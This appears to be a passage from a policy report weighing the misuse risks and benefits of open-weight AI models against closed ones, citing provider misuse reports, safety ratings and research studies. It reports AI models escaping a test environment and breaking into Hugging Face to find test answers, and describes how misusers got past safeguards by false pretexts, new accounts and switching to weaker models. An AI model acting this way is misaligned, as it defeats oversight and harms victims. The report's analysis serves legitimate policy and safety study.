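The provider of a closed model occasionally sees requests from people who think they are using a different model. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. One of those customers, probably connected to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of one person. People who use an open-weight model through a hosted service therefore can't be sure who sees their requests.

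### The same request from an attacker and a defender

The best-known case of AI-assisted hacking shows how hard misuse can be to recognise. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its coding tool, to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the model carried out 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people mainly chose the targets and approved the important steps. The operators had told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Anthropic eventually recognised the misuse from the sustained pattern of activity.

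Their story was plausible because security companies do use Claude this way. A request to find a software flaw looks the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker, so a filter that refuses every such request blocks both. To tell them apart, the provider needs to know who the customer is, whether the system's owner has agreed to the test, and what else the account has been doing.

Other kinds of misuse look even more ordinary. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to obtain goods for Russian government and defence customers despite European trade controls, and most of the work was price enquiries and tender documents. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of a legitimate companion app, and Anthropic says that no single conversation revealed the deception or the scheme to profit from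 it.

In biology, the provider may be unable to tell whether work is harmful even when it can read the whole conversation. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins, which can lead to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic had built its filter to keep novices away from known weapons, so the filter let most of this work through, as intended. A third researcher, one of the reseller's customers, had Claude draft an entire grant application on how poxviruses disable the immune system, which took about an hour. Anthropic concludes that in such fields a filter "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that it should offer the strongest biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

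Filters work much better when the danger is clear from the request. Over several weeks, a researcher outside the US exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting highly lethal bird flu to mammals. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weaker models, because the filters on the stronger ones block this kind of work. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical, and much less than a stronger model would have given. This is good evidence that a safeguard can reduce misuse even if no one notices the user or bans the account.

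### False alarms

A provider that tries to catch more misuse will also flag more innocent people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service has 10 million users and 100 of them are planning a serious crime. A detector that catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 90 criminals and about 100,000 innocent people. Reviewers would have to read more than 1,100 accounts for each real case. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.01%, there would be about 11 innocent accounts for each real one, but such a detector would probably miss more of the criminals.

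Reviewers must then decide what to do about worrying accounts. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada, and human reviewers examined the account. OpenAI later told a Canadian minister in a letter that it had banned the user but not told the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning". About eight months after being flagged, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge and then herself, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that she had also opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her.

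OpenAI saw and recognised the use, and it cut off the shooter's access to its chatbot months before the shooting. But there is no sign that she needed a chatbot to carry out the attack. The most valuable thing OpenAI had was a possible warning, which it did not pass on. If she had used a downloaded model on her own computer, no company would have had that warning.

### How much harm came first

Providers usually say what an operation had done by the time they stopped it, though they are less consistent about when it began. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds a romance scam, very probably run from Cambodia, to Anthropic's cases:

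| Operation | Reported by | Known duration | Harm before the provider stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Anthropic | no start date; ten-day investigation | about 30 targets, a handful of successful break-ins |
| Data thieves with a customer's stolen key | Anthropic | about three weeks on that key | broke into a French retail chain, among others |
| Lone French-speaking activist with stolen keys | Anthropic | a month | entered at least 14 of 42 targets |
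| Dating apps | Anthropic | at least two weeks | at least 25,000 people talked to fake personas |
| Romance scam aimed at Indonesian men | OpenAI | not given | probably hundreds of victims a month |
| About 70 fake news sites | Anthropic | not given | 8,913 articles, most with little sign of readers |
| Surveillance of social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Anthropic | pilot stage | none found against real targets |

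A provider has very little time to stop a break-in. In one of Anthropic's cases, the thieves went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A human investigator who reacts the next morning would be too late to help that company, but may still protect others. During the espionage investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations, which gave them a chance to shut the intruders out. The formula above doesn't include this benefit because it covers only misuse prevented.

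Propaganda is slower because its makers have to write the material, set up accounts and find an audience, and the provider can often watch them do it before anything reaches the public. This should make bans more effective, but the small audiences in the reports are weak evidence that the bans worked. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and it attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Most of the 8,913 articles might have gone unread even without a ban. By contrast, a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that already had a radio station was making daily broadcasts of material produced with Claude.

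OpenAI warns that its evidence for the scam comes mostly from what the scammers typed, and that it can't verify their claims. Criminals may exaggerate their takings to their bosses. But a provider also can't count victims who never appear in a conversation with its model.

### After the ban

Anthropic cut off the platform for virologists in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform again, using subscriptions under new identities. The platform's users had continued to reach Claude through other companies whose data Anthropic did not retain. The platform also began sending a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse.

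One person in rural Bangladesh who produced fake political news went through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's answers on a huge scale to train its Qwen models. When Alibaba lost access to a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, it quickly moved to another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes a probably Russian influence operation that came back to ChatGPT after an earlier ban.

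People who don't come back after a refusal or ban may be using another model instead. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user's later status reports suggested to OpenAI that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The wider programme ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own machines. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the ban did not affect the finished system, which runs on local models.

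The Malian case shows how open weights reduce the value of monitoring closed models. A banned user loses only the closed model's advantage over the best alternative, and every capable open-weight release shrinks that advantage. Closed providers' bans may look weak today partly because other developers have already published good models, so someone who argues that the next release is harmless because bans don't work may be relying on the effects of earlier releases.

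Switching to an open-weight model still has drawbacks. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups in China that disguised their location to use ChatGPT, even though Chinese open-weight models were freely available to them. OpenAI does not know why. They may have found ChatGPT better or more convenient, and in either case losing it set them back at least a little.

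Strong safeguards at one company can also push misuse towards another with weaker ones. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, tried to extract the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Shortly before the release of GLM-5.3, Zhipu's staff turned instead to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic is a competitor with a grievance, and its account does not establish how much GLM-5.3 gained. But if the account is right, a gap in the monitoring of closed models helped produce the most capable open-weight model for hacking, without any of the original models' safeguards.

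### What a provider can still do

Monitoring does not have to catch every misuse to be worthwhile. Providers of closed models keep several powers that they would lose by publishing the weights. The UK AI Security Institute lists detecting and disrupting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses appear, controlling who has access, and withdrawing the model. According to the institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, once weights are public, the closest a developer can come to withdrawal is to halt downloads and replace the model with a safer one.

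Providers have used all of these powers. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and OpenAI says it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic improved its filters for hacking, and it has since added filters for explosives and other weapons. It can now require suspicious users to prove their identity. It also retires old models, which forced the bird flu researcher to move from Sonnet 4 to Haiku 4.5, though both were weak models. The Grok case showed that a company can restrict a feature within days of deciding to.

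A company that detects misuse can help others detect it too. OpenAI told Anthropic about a propagandist in Kenya who had returned after a ban, and Anthropic found and removed the same operation from Claude. Anthropic also publishes identifying details that social networks and security companies can use to look for the same people.

Monitoring may also deter people who never show up in these reports, such as members of child abuse forums that forbid cloud services, and counts of banned accounts don't measure this effect.

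In 2024 NTIA acknowledged that the protections available to closed models "might end up providing significant additional protection". It also said there was little technical understanding of how well different safeguards worked. The records since then make the first statement look more likely, at least for some uses, but they add much less to the understanding of how well different safeguards work.

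### Bans without a denominator

Nobody outside the companies knows how much misuse there was to catch. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned in one year for using Claude for malicious hacking would be 83% of the total if there were 1,000 such accounts, but less than 1% if there were 100,000. A rise in bans from one year to the next could mean better detection, more misuse or both.

Anthropic's two reports and OpenAI's June 2026 report give no overall detection or false-alarm rate. The closest figure is for a single Iranian group that was building malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic admits that the safeguards were less consistent when the purpose was less obvious. Because that refusal rate covers only the most obvious requests, it is probably close to the best the safeguards can do.

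Some indirect evidence also suggests that monitoring misses cases. Anthropic describes nine influence operations, and it began investigating two of them after tips from outsiders, one from OpenAI and one from the research project All Eyes on Wagner. Its own systems had apparently not caught either. Two out of nine is not a miss rate, though, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and outsiders can report only the operations they notice.

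Anthropic also says that only one of its misuse cases, which was one of illicit training, involved its most capable models, Fable and the Mythos class. Zhipu's failure with Fable suggests that better safeguards are part of the reason. But it could also be that misuse of those models is harder to detect, and Anthropic's figures are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

An outside auditor could directly measure how much misuse a provider catches. It could open, say, 200 accounts that imitate known kinds of misuse in a harmless form, and count how many the provider stops and how quickly. Another 200 accounts with similar but legitimate requests would give the false-alarm rate. The auditor would have to open some of the accounts through resellers and under zero-retention agreements, since testing only ordinary accounts would overstate how much the provider catches. It could also reopen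 accounts after each ban to see how long the provider takes to notice.

### Where monitoring matters most

Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports the view that monitoring closed models has a real advantage, but its size is unknown and varies greatly between kinds of misuse. The advantage is probably largest for work close to known biological weapons, because few legitimate users need that help, the danger is often clear from the request, and a filter can block the request before any harm occurs. Monitoring probably also helps a good deal against people with little skill or determination, who may give up after one refusal or ban.

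The advantage of monitoring is less certain for hacking. Defenders need the same help as attackers, break-ins can take only hours, and the more determined groups have ways to return after a ban. A provider can still cut a campaign short and warn its victims, as Anthropic did in September 2025. State agencies with their own engineers and local models would lose the least from a ban, although some evidently still prefer closed services.

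A developer who publishes weights therefore gives up much more protection in some areas than in others. The loss could be large for a model that could help a novice with a known pathogen, even if closed providers catch only a minority of all misuse, but it may be close to nothing for a model that is mainly misused for political spam.

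## How safety practice differs between developers

Nearly all the published evidence on monitoring comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither is a typical closed developer. They had the two highest scores among the nine companies rated in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. xAI, whose Grok models are also closed, came seventh. How much protection closed access gives may therefore depend a great deal on the developer.

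### Three ratings of developers

For the July 2026 index, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. Seven independent experts graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. An A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study for the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers, which are their published policies on how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

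| Company | Best known for | Safety Index, overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | SaferAI's score for its framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | closed models | 2.66 | C+ | B− | 34% |
| OpenAI | closed models | 2.28 | C+ | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | closed models | 2.01 | C+ | C | 20% |
| Meta | open models | 1.32 | D+ | D− | 21% |
| Z.AI | open models | 0.88 | F | C− | none published |
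| Alibaba Cloud | open models | 0.87 | F | C− | none published |
| xAI | closed models | 0.65 | D− | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | open models | 0.47 | F | D− | none published |
| Mistral | open models | 0.33 | F | F | none published |

The four companies best known for closed models average 1.90 on the Safety Index, and the other five, the open-weight developers, average 0.77. But scores vary widely among the closed developers. Anthropic scores about two points higher than xAI, which is nearly twice the difference between the group averages, and three of the open-weight developers also score higher than xAI.

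The grades for current harms are based mainly on models' safety test results and the company's record of incidents. Z.AI and Alibaba are only one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while xAI failed, partly because Grok made sexual images. In risk assessment, which covers how companies test for dangerous abilities, both Chinese companies failed and the three leaders got the same grade. A good grade for current harms is less reassuring for an open-weight model, though, because the safety tests use the model as released and users can remove its refusals.

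SaferAI's scores also vary widely for the measures companies commit to take against risks, including filters, monitoring and protection of the weights from theft. Anthropic scored 41% on these, OpenAI 38%, Google DeepMind 27% and xAI 5%. Even the highest-scoring companies fall far short of what Stelling and colleagues would expect of a nuclear operator. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score only 51% overall.

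A third rating reverses the order of open and closed developers. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from the Stanford research centre CRFM, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones on average and in every category. IBM came first with 95 points, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney, both closed, tied for last with 14.

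IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, raises that average considerably. Its score of 95 contributes 19 points to the mean of the five companies. Alibaba scored only 26 and DeepSeek 32, and Meta was also in the bottom half. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that companies selling mainly to other businesses also scored above average, so demanding customers may explain IBM's high score just as well as its release of weights does.

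Transparency is also different from safety. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* explains that a model is open if the public can get its weights, while a company is transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. Some of that information, such as the company's energy use, has no bearing on misuse.

### What the scores leave out

All three ratings depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure. It sent the companies a survey to fill some of the gaps, but only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.AI answered.

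xAI had answered for every earlier edition. Its score fell from 1.17 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 0.65 seven months later, and some of that fall may reflect the missing survey. Its failing grade for current harms was the same in both editions.

A company's published commitments may also not reflect what it does. xAI committed to sharing its evaluation results, but according to Stelling and colleagues it released Grok 4 without the document that would normally contain them. It also removed specific capability thresholds that had been in a draft of its framework, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. Even 16% may therefore overstate xAI's safety practice. For a company with strong internal controls but a vague framework, the figure would be too low.

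Frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. The institute's reviewers criticised the new version because it weakened a commitment to pause development unilaterally if the risks became too great. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from such commitments.

The two ratings are not fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence to assess the companies' frameworks. SaferAI also helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third in SaferAI's ranking. The two ratings still disagree about Meta. SaferAI put Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta's commitments are more explicit, while the institute, which also considers research and testing, put Meta well below Google DeepMind.

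The main problem with using these scores to estimate the marginal effect of a release is that none of them measures how much misuse a company blocks. Anthropic's score of 2.66 does not mean that it prevents four times as much misuse as xAI. The Safety Index includes whistleblower protection, military contracts and whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. These may matter for other reasons, but a company could improve on all of them without stopping any more scammers.

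Outside audits could supply some of the missing evidence. The institute's reviewers found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and that none had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the reviewers assessed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a company follows its framework, which readers cannot tell from the framework alone.

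### Testing the safeguards

Direct tests of safeguards come closer to measuring what a closed provider blocks. The research non-profit FAR.AI found in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far easier to misuse than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood every attack tried. Anthropic also found that Claude's safeguards held in its own tests, which it published two months later alongside its warning about GLM-5.3.

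The agreement between the two is useful because FAR.AI has no model to sell, but it does not show that Claude is secure. FAR.AI describes its test as a floor and held back some attacks, and determined groups had clearly got some use out of Claude before Anthropic banned them.

A developer's rating for risk assessment may not reflect how strong its safeguards are. Google DeepMind received the same C+ for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI, but Gemini's safeguards were much weaker than those of their models in FAR.AI's test. A company can test carefully for dangerous abilities and still do a poor job of keeping them from people who would misuse them. Four models are too few to show how often this happens.

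Open-weight models can have weak safeguards even before anyone modifies them. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and sensitive biology tasks it was given, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Refusals can also hinder legitimate security work. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in because closed American models would not help, Axios reported.

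Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large safety differences between leading models working as autonomous agents, with open-weight models faring worst. This matters to a business choosing an agent, but it is weaker evidence about criminal misuse, because criminals may want a model that does whatever they tell it.

### Careful and careless open releases

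Open-weight developers also differ in how they test models before release. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety testing, which included training copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out that OpenAI still made the decision under its own rules and without external oversight. They write that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

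The delay could not stop people from changing the model after release, and hundreds of versions with the refusals removed have since appeared. But OpenAI had already tested the model in roughly that condition, so it had some basis for predicting what those versions could do. A developer that tests only the version it publishes, with refusals intact, has much less basis for such predictions.

OpenAI's test was unusual. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the most downloaded language models that ten organisations released in 2025, and for six image and video generators, which they selected because people often use them for deepfakes. They recorded whether each report mentioned five kinds of safeguard suited to open weights:

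| Safeguard | Language models (of 10) | Image and video generators (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing harmful material from training data | 6 | 2 |
| Training the model to resist later tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Testing the model after deliberate tampering | 1 (gpt-oss) | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | 0 |
| Tracing copies and modified versions | 0 | 0 |

The six mentions in the first row vary in length. IBM gave the subject a whole section, while Alibaba and Google gave it one to three sentences. None of the five safeguards appears in the reports for DeepSeek-R1, Z.AI's GLM-4.5 or Stable Diffusion 1.x, a family of small image generators with a long record of misuse.

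Casper and colleagues stress that a safeguard may exist even if the report does not mention it. They did not judge whether the measures worked, and they left out safeguards that apply equally to closed models. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia, for example, have published separate filter models to run alongside their main ones. These filters can help a business that wants a safe product, but someone with bad intentions can leave them off.

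Z.AI's practice changed from one release to the next. It had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. Two months later, it held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while selected security partners tried the model, and it offered to scan open-source projects for flaws.

Two weeks is enough to fix some software, but selected defenders had four months with Claude Mythos Preview before a comparable model was public. Staging also gives a developer time to find a problem and cancel the release. But its effect on misuse ends once the weights are released, and Z.AI acknowledged that it would then have no control over how people modified or used the model.

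Other developers have published capable models with little public evidence about their risks. In July 2025, *Beyond the Binary* criticised Meta for releasing its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, though the framework did not require Meta to publish one. The French company Mistral had a policy on moderating what users type but had published no further tests of dangerous abilities. With no common standard, one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a comparable one after minimal testing.

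### The weakest closed model and the strongest

These differences make general comparisons of open and closed models unreliable. A small open-weight model that its developer has tested against attacks may well add less risk than a powerful closed model with poor filters. Assessing the risk a release adds requires identifying the closed models people could otherwise use and finding out how well each provider guards them.

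FAR.AI argues that a person refused by one model will probably try several others, so security depends heavily on whichever accessible, capable model has the weakest safeguards. In the fraud example, an open release added 27 frauds a year when the only equally good closed model blocked 90% of misuse. If a second closed model, just as good, blocks only 20%, and everyone turned away by the first provider tries the second, the release adds only about five.

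But the second model has to be nearly as capable as the open-weight model for this to work. If it raises the success rate only from 2% to 3%, while the open-weight model raises it to 5%, the release adds about 20 frauds. Grok 4.5's weak safeguards alone are therefore little evidence about the effect of releasing GLM-5.3, which also depends on how well Grok 4.5 can build an exploit.

One company's carelessness also does not weaken another's safeguards. A criminal who could get past Grok's filters was no closer to using Claude Mythos Preview, but could download GLM-5.3, which built exploits about as well as Mythos Preview did. The open release of GLM-5.3 therefore supplied an ability that closed access to Mythos Preview was withholding.

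The weakest closed models could also improve, since every weakness FAR.AI found in its test was of a known type for which defences exist. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard made up of defences that other developers already use. If xAI and Google adopted this standard, the next open release of a dangerous model would add more harm than it would today.

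## Who uses downloadable weights, and for what benefit

The benefit of releasing a model's weights, like the harm, depends on what people can do with closed models instead. A company that wants its emails summarised can buy that service from any provider of closed models, but a researcher who wants to find which layers of a model make it refuse a request needs the weights.

### What researchers do with the weights

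The most detailed evidence on how researchers use downloadable weights comes from *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers the most-cited papers from 2019 to 2024 that named one of eight families of open-weight language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral, in the title or abstract. Of about 550 papers, the study kept the 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights. A similar search for closed models produced 137 papers.

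They sorted the 258 papers by use. Many papers appear in more than one row:

| Use | Share of papers | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | in a limited form |
| Examining the model's internal workings | 27% | in a very limited form |
| Compressing the model so that it needs less hardware | 27% | no |
| Other changes to how the model works | 16% | no |
| Continued pretraining, to widen its general knowledge | about 8% | no |
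| Combining models, or parts of them | about 8% | no |
| Testing the model on different hardware | 1% | no |

An eighth use is prompting, which means giving a model input and studying its output. It works equally well with closed models, and all 129 papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3 relied on it. None of those papers fine-tuned either model, so Miller and colleagues searched separately and found eight papers that fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 through OpenAI's service.

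In June 2025 that service accepted up to 512 megabytes of training data unless the customer asked for more, half the limit at the start of the CSET project. Customers could choose among three training methods but could not see what changed inside the model. The service would not have supported the work in most of the papers that fine-tuned or examined an open-weight model, although this was hard to judge because some authors had not reported how much data they used.

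Some of the results were useful well beyond the original paper. One university team changed how GPT-2 handles long texts so that it needed less memory, and at least seven other papers in the sample used the method. Researchers in Singapore found the layers of Llama 2 and Mistral that matter most for safety and edited them to make the models resist jailbreaks. A team at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open-weight models on chemistry problems, and one of them beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks.

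Universities took part in 87% of the papers and companies in 50%, often together. About 65% had an author at an American organisation and 38% had one in China, with the United Kingdom and Canada next at 6% each. The sample therefore provides very little evidence about researchers in poorer countries. It also overrepresents universities, because companies publish less of their work.

### Papers that might exist anyway

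The study shows that researchers use weights for work that closed services don't allow, but it can't show how much research would disappear without a particular release. Llama 2 came out in July 2023 and the first Mistral model about three months later. If Meta had kept Llama 2 private, many of the 58 teams that used its weights could presumably have done similar work on Mistral. If every open-weight model had been withheld, nobody could have done most of the work in the table.

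The 258 papers also can't be used to estimate what share of research on open-weight models needs the weights, because Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open-weight model, for which a closed one could have served as well. Closed providers could offer deeper access than they do. They hold back partly to protect their intellectual property, as Miller and colleagues note, so some of the benefit of open weights comes from a commercial choice that could change.

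Much of this research uses models far less capable than GLM-5.3, so a government could restrict the most dangerous releases without affecting that work. GPT-2, released in 2019, accounts for 49 of the 258 papers. Most of the other models have between 7 and 70 billion weights and can run on one specialised chip or a small cluster. Such restrictions would still block studies of how the most capable models work inside, and those may be the models that most need studying.

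### Downloads, tokens and savings

Download counts are the usual evidence about users who don't publish papers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Until late 2022, models from Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of them. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, those from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads and those from American developers for 15.8%. More than half were of models uploaded by users without a listed affiliation or by international online groups, but many of these users and groups repackage models that somebody else trained. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, puts the Chinese share of downloads at 41% a year later, though some of that rise may come from a different way of counting.

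Download counts are a poor measure of use. One download can put a model on a server that a million people rely on, while thousands more can come from software that never sends the model a prompt. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, automatically downloads an old Meta model for its own tests. Two re-uploaded copies of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 accounted for 3.5% of downloads of models less than a year old, but that figure doesn't distinguish illustrators from people making abuse images.

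Records of paid use are better evidence, although they miss everyone who runs a model privately. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models and handles just under 1% of the market. Closed models processed 80% of the tokens there, at about six times the price of open ones. Open-weight models typically caught up with the best closed models' test scores within three to six months.

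Nagle and Yue then looked for customers who were using a closed model when a cheaper open-weight one scored better. They estimate that switching would have saved all such customers across the market $24.8 billion in 2025. Customers were already saving $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion by using open-weight models. This range is closer to a realised benefit, though the $24.8 billion figure is quoted more often.

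The $24.8 billion may not be wasted, since Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may have reasons to prefer a closed model that price and test scores don't capture, such as trust in the supplier or the cost of switching. Their estimates may also understate the benefits of open weights, because they leave out fine-tuned models, new products built on open weights, and customers of closed providers that cut prices in response to free competitors. Those customers may benefit from open weights without using them. The 80% share is already dated. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) describes a sharp rise in the use of open-weight models after January 2025, though use of closed models grew too.

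Whether cheap models lead people to use AI more is also unsettled. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, associates a 10% lower price with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But that figure comes from comparing different models, and the expensive ones are often better. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* makes a preliminary estimate that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10%, which would mean customers spend most of the savings on more AI.

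How much a lower price is worth depends on the job. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on decisions about cancer treatment. The closed Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 14.5% higher than the open-weight GLM-5.1 and cost 5.5 times as much, but the whole test cost only $20.68 with Claude and $3.73 with GLM. A hospital should not accept worse advice to save $17, although it might accept a slightly weaker model to keep patients' records on site. A company that sorts millions of routine messages a day might choose the cheaper model because of the same price ratio.

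### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, stole credentials and moved through several of the company's internal systems. The company's security team wanted to use a model to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried closed models, but the work meant submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, whose weights are downloadable, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also meant that none of the stolen credentials in the log were sent outside the company for analysis.

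Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports from Hugging Face's later, longer account that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. By then OpenAI had disclosed that the attackers were its own models, which had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to a test. So closed models running inside their developer's own systems carried out the break-in, and an open-weight model helped with the cleanup.

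This is probably the clearest recorded case of a defender gaining from open weights. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in telling the story because its business is hosting such models, but it writes that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

How much the team gained depends on what else it could have used. DeepSeek V4-Pro was already public, and reading a log is easier than writing an exploit, so an older open-weight model might have done nearly as well. A closed provider could also have approved the team in advance. In May, Anthropic had announced a Cyber Verification Program that lifts some safeguards for security professionals, and its description mentions searching for flaws and testing defences. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, the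 security chief of another company, Noma Security, complained that no leading provider offered a verified route for people responding to a break-in. Such a route would remove most of GLM-5.2's speed advantage, but running the model locally would still keep stolen passwords in-house.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, shows how much defenders can gain from a closed model. About 50 organisations received access to Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in important software, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, in the project's first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

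The Firefox comparison is useful because Opus 4.6 is roughly as good at hacking as GLM-5.2, which was the best open-weight model in June. The two searches covered different versions of the browser, and Mozilla may have put more effort into the later one. Still, the comparison suggests that restricted access gave those defenders help no open-weight model could yet provide.

Finding flaws makes software safer only once somebody fixes them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public list of flaws in open-source software had grown to 37,966 entries by November, with only 217 marked as fixed and more than 1,600 as duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports.

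The count from VulnCheck, which sells security data, leaves out a lot. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the list covers only open-source projects to which Anthropic reported flaws, not what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repaired in their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed the 217 on the list, and VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. But Anthropic agrees that repair is now the bottleneck, and says some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly.

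The same bottleneck limits the defensive benefit of GLM-5.3. Publishing the weights lets many more people search for flaws, but the same volunteers still have to repair them. Companies that search their own code are less constrained, because they can also fix it. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security service patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary commercial model.

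Open weights matter more to a company that is not allowed to send its code to an outside provider, or that Anthropic has not selected for access. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that even then, a defender should compare the cost of the whole process, including checking the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed model costs $2,000 to run and reports 100 possible flaws, while an open-weight model costs $200 and reports 250. If 50 of each model's reports are real and an engineer charges $100 to check each report, every real flaw costs $240 to find with the closed model and $504 with the open one.

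### Size, price, documentation and licence

A very large open-weight model offers fewer of the benefits in the CSET study to an ordinary laboratory, which can download Kimi K3 but probably can't afford to retrain it. Most users will rent such a model as a service, so its benefit to them depends largely on the price. In January 2025 DeepSeek R1 cost about a twenty-seventh as much per token as OpenAI's o1-preview. Kimi K3 was no such bargain. Taboga gives the cost of putting it and five other models through the same set of tests in 2026:

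| Model | Weights | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|
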